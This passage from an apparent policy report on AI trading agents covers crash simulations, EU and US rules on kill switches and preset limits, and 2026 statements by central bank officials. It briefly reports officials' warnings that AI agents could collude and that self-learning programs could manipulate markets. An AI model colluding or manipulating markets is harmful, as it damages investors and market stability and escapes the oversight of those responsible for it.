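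In the version in the table, the cap applies on days when agents' trading reaches 20% of normal volume, and limits that trading to 10%. No single firm can tell when that happens, so someone has to add up every firm's trades. Kohli proposes that firms submit totals with a little random noise added to protect clients' privacy. When the totals covered ten million clients, the cap worked as well as with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

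These figures need a lot of caution. Kohli is the study's only author and used an AI assistant to help write the simulation software, though anyone can check the public code and results. The agents follow rules that Kohli wrote and aren't language models. The simulated market has no bonds and no traders who anticipate the agents' orders, although such traders mattered a great deal in February 2018. Many results rest on three to six runs, and the margins of error cover only chance differences between runs, not errors in the model. In the 2020 replay, the three remedies reduced the extra fall from 858 basis points to 252, with a margin of error of 263.

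None of the remedies involves a human decision during the crash. Clients in the simulation talk to their agents but never veto a trade, and no manager pauses a program. The study therefore can't show whether people would do better or worse than the automatic remedies.

### Automatic brakes in a second simulation

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models traded a single position, then put hundreds of agents that decide the same way into a simulated market.

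A crash the size of the one in May 2010 cut the price by 9.2% without these agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell. If the extra fall came from a simple feedback loop, its gain was about 0.47, far higher than in Kohli's market. In another test, a single fake headline led all three models to sell everything. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

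The pause that US exchanges apply to large shares didn't start in any of the 300 runs with the headline. In real markets that pause begins only after a share has spent 15 seconds at a price limit, so it may be too slow for a crash of this kind. Two standard controls removed both effects: an automatic halt that froze the agents' orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and a hard loss limit in software outside the model.

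However, the term "loss limit" can refer to rules with opposite effects. A limit that blocks an agent's orders after a loss removes a seller from the market, whereas a stop-loss order or a drawdown rule like Kohli's adds a seller. A regulator who required every agent to have a loss limit without specifying which kind could easily make a crash worse.

These controls are preset, so they show the value of a brake that acts as fast as the agents do. A person watching the simulated market would have had one decision cycle to notice the headline, doubt it and intervene.

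### What the law requires

The European Union's main requirements are in RTS 6, a technical standard under the MiFID II law on investment services. It applies to investment firms whose programs decide whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to place an order, with little or no human involvement. Each firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all trading venues. While the programs trade, the trader in charge and a separate risk control team must monitor them in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem.

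RTS 6 also requires preset limits on the price, value and volume of orders. After a set number of repeated trades, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Nobody at the firm has to veto a trade that is working as designed. Staff must watch for signs of disorderly trading, but a sale that follows the rule may look orderly to the firm. The kill function also does not close existing positions. If a hedge fund in the cash-futures trade had sold its bonds and then cancelled its order to buy back the futures, it would lose money if bond prices recovered and would still face margin calls.

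The required stress tests have a similar gap. Once a year, firms must check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, but a program could pass both tests and still sell into a market with no buyers.

Many of the investors in the earlier crises fall outside these rules. MiFID II exempts pension funds and the managers of investment funds, unless they trade directly as members of an exchange. They mostly trade through brokers, whose own programs must comply. A broker can block an order that looks like a mistake, but it doesn't control the client's target weights or leverage.

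In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading. Such briefings guide supervisors and don't create new legal duties for firms, so RTS 6 remains the legal basis for the kill function and the monitoring requirement.

The EU AI Act has a broader duty of human oversight, but that duty doesn't cover portfolio management. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The Act lists only two financial uses as high-risk, and a robo-adviser that rebalances savings does neither of them. One is judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and the other is assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. If clients use the robo-adviser through a chatbot,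 the Act's transparency rules still require it to make clear that they are dealing with a machine. Under MiFID II, the firm remains responsible for whether automated advice suits the client.

US law relies more on preset limits. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors. Brokers' surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The CFTC, which regulates futures, proposed mandatory kill switches in 2015, but withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

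Knight Capital, a large market maker, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the market access rule. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software made about four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff knew something was wrong but couldn't find the cause. At one point they removed new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. A kill switch would have helped because every trade was a mistake, whereas in a liquidity crisis someone has to decide whether a correct trade has become too harmful to make.

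### What officials said in 2026

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for all agents' actions is "unlikely to be realistic". Her argument also covered shopping and payments, where an agent might make dozens of small purchases for one customer.

For now, people make most of the decisions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports the results of a survey of financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These firms don't represent the whole sector. Breeden likewise thinks that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

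The FCA wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, with human oversight in place before a firm uses them. It also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If such reports covered cases where staff stopped an AI agent, they would provide evidence of successful overrides, which usually leave no public trace.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had argued that pension schemes should be able to supply capital quickly. In November he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The committee expressed similar concerns that month about agents that respond to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank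 warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave the fullest list of dangers in Milan on 16 November. *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) covers trading as one topic among several. CNA reports that he was concerned about herding, self-learning programs that manipulate markets, and agents that speed up bank runs by moving customers' deposits. The Fed had just published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but the worries they cited were cyberattacks, borrowing to fund AI investment, and disappointing profits.

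Barr's concern about herding centres on traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Adding more providers might not solve this, because it made no difference to market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation and models from different companies are similar. Barr also warned that highly leveraged hedge funds could set off cascading sales if investors turned against AI companies, according to TNOnline's *Fed*. That danger would exist even if people placed every order.

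On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. The Board's recommendations have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

### Stopping every agent at once

Breeden raised the possibility, as a question for research rather than a proposal, of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They may also explore whether designers could build public goals into agents' objectives. An agent penalized for the damage its sales do to the market would sell less when price impact is high, which the formulas for leveraged funds can't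 do.

The case for a market-wide switch is strongest when agents act on a shared error, such as a fake headline. No firm can see that hundreds of others are about to place the same order, and a firm that stops alone leaves its clients holding shares while the others sell.

A switch that stops all automated agents would stop those that buy as well as those that sell. Suppose that after bad news, people want to sell 10 and buy 7. Agents with volatility targets sell 6, while agents that keep fixed weights or make markets buy 5, so the total net sale is 4. If officials stop all the agents, the net sale drops to 3, a small gain. If the agents had been buying 8 instead of 5, stopping them would raise the net sale from 1 to 3.

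The price also depends on how many standing orders remain. If agents supply half of those orders and price impact is linear, switching them off doubles the impact of every sale. The remaining net sale of 3 then moves the price as much as a net sale of 6 did before, more than the original 4 would have. Hall's warning about the supply of liquidity presumably matters for the design of a switch because turning agents off does more harm the more markets rely on them as buyers.

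Officials would have to see the agents' purchases and sales separately to know which case they were in. EU firms can already trace each order to the program behind it, but a regulator can't tell from that whether the program is an AI agent or a fixed formula. The distinction may not be very useful anyway, since a volatility target has the same effect in both. If traders could guess when officials would use the switch, some would sell early, as they did before past halts.

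Kohli's cap on trading is a milder alternative because it slows the agents without removing them. On its own, the cap was active on nearly 15% of days, which is often for a crisis measure. When Kohli combined it with slower trading and varied settings, it was active on only 0.7% of days.

### Approval, supervision and preset limits

The three ways for people to control an agent differ mainly in whether people decide before each trade, during trading, or long before trading starts.

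People can approve each trade when there are few trades and time to think. An investment committee, for example, can approve a monthly rebalancing in one meeting. But if a robo-adviser with a million clients had a rule that called for selling a quarter of every client's shares after a volatile day, staff would need more than 8,000 hours to spend 30 seconds on each account. In practice, one manager would approve the whole batch, which amounts to deciding whether to pause trading across the firm.

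The firm could instead ask clients to approve the trades. This might spread the orders over several days, as slower execution does, depending on when clients reply. In Kohli's model, a client has a 25% chance of talking to the agent the day after a typical price move, and a 70% chance after a move four times as large. If clients approved trades in those conversations, most of the selling would still happen on one day, and purchases for clients who didn't reply wouldn't happen. Kohli didn't test this version, and real clients might refuse more often than they agreed.

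Supervision with a stop button is much less demanding, because people can ignore thousands of routine trades and step in when something looks wrong. It works for errors that last for minutes, as at Knight, if staff are willing to stop everything before they know the cause. It works less well in a liquidity crisis, because each firm's supervisors see only their own orders, while the danger comes from the total across firms. When supervisors at many firms do react, they may all withdraw at once, as trading firms did in May 2010.

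Limits that people set in advance act as fast as the trading program and don't depend on anyone staying calm. Suppose a client has 60 in shares, and the drawdown rule calls for selling 30. A limit could spread the sale over five days, at 6 a day. If shares fall 10% after the first day's sale, the client loses 5.4, while a client who sold all 30 at once loses 3. If shares rise 10% instead, the slower seller gains 2.4 more. Kohli finds that slower trading benefits clients on average because they pay less in price impact.

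Preset limits are hard to choose well because no one knows what the next crisis will look like. A limit on daily sales would have reduced the pressure on the gilt market in 2022 only if lenders had agreed to wait. It is also hard to set one limit that suits both a calm market and one in which price impact is five times as large.

The three methods can work together. Barr's suggested safeguards for bank customers' AI agents combine explicit consent for specific actions with technical limits on what the agents can do (金融界, *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险*, 2026). In one workable division for investment portfolios, clients or committees would approve changes to the targets and risk rules, preset limits would control how fast the program trades towards the targets, and staff would keep a stop button for errors.

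People would then also need a way to make exceptions. RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its own limits have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must first check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This human override removes a safeguard, much as the LME's night staff did in March 2022 when they switched off the price bands for nickel.
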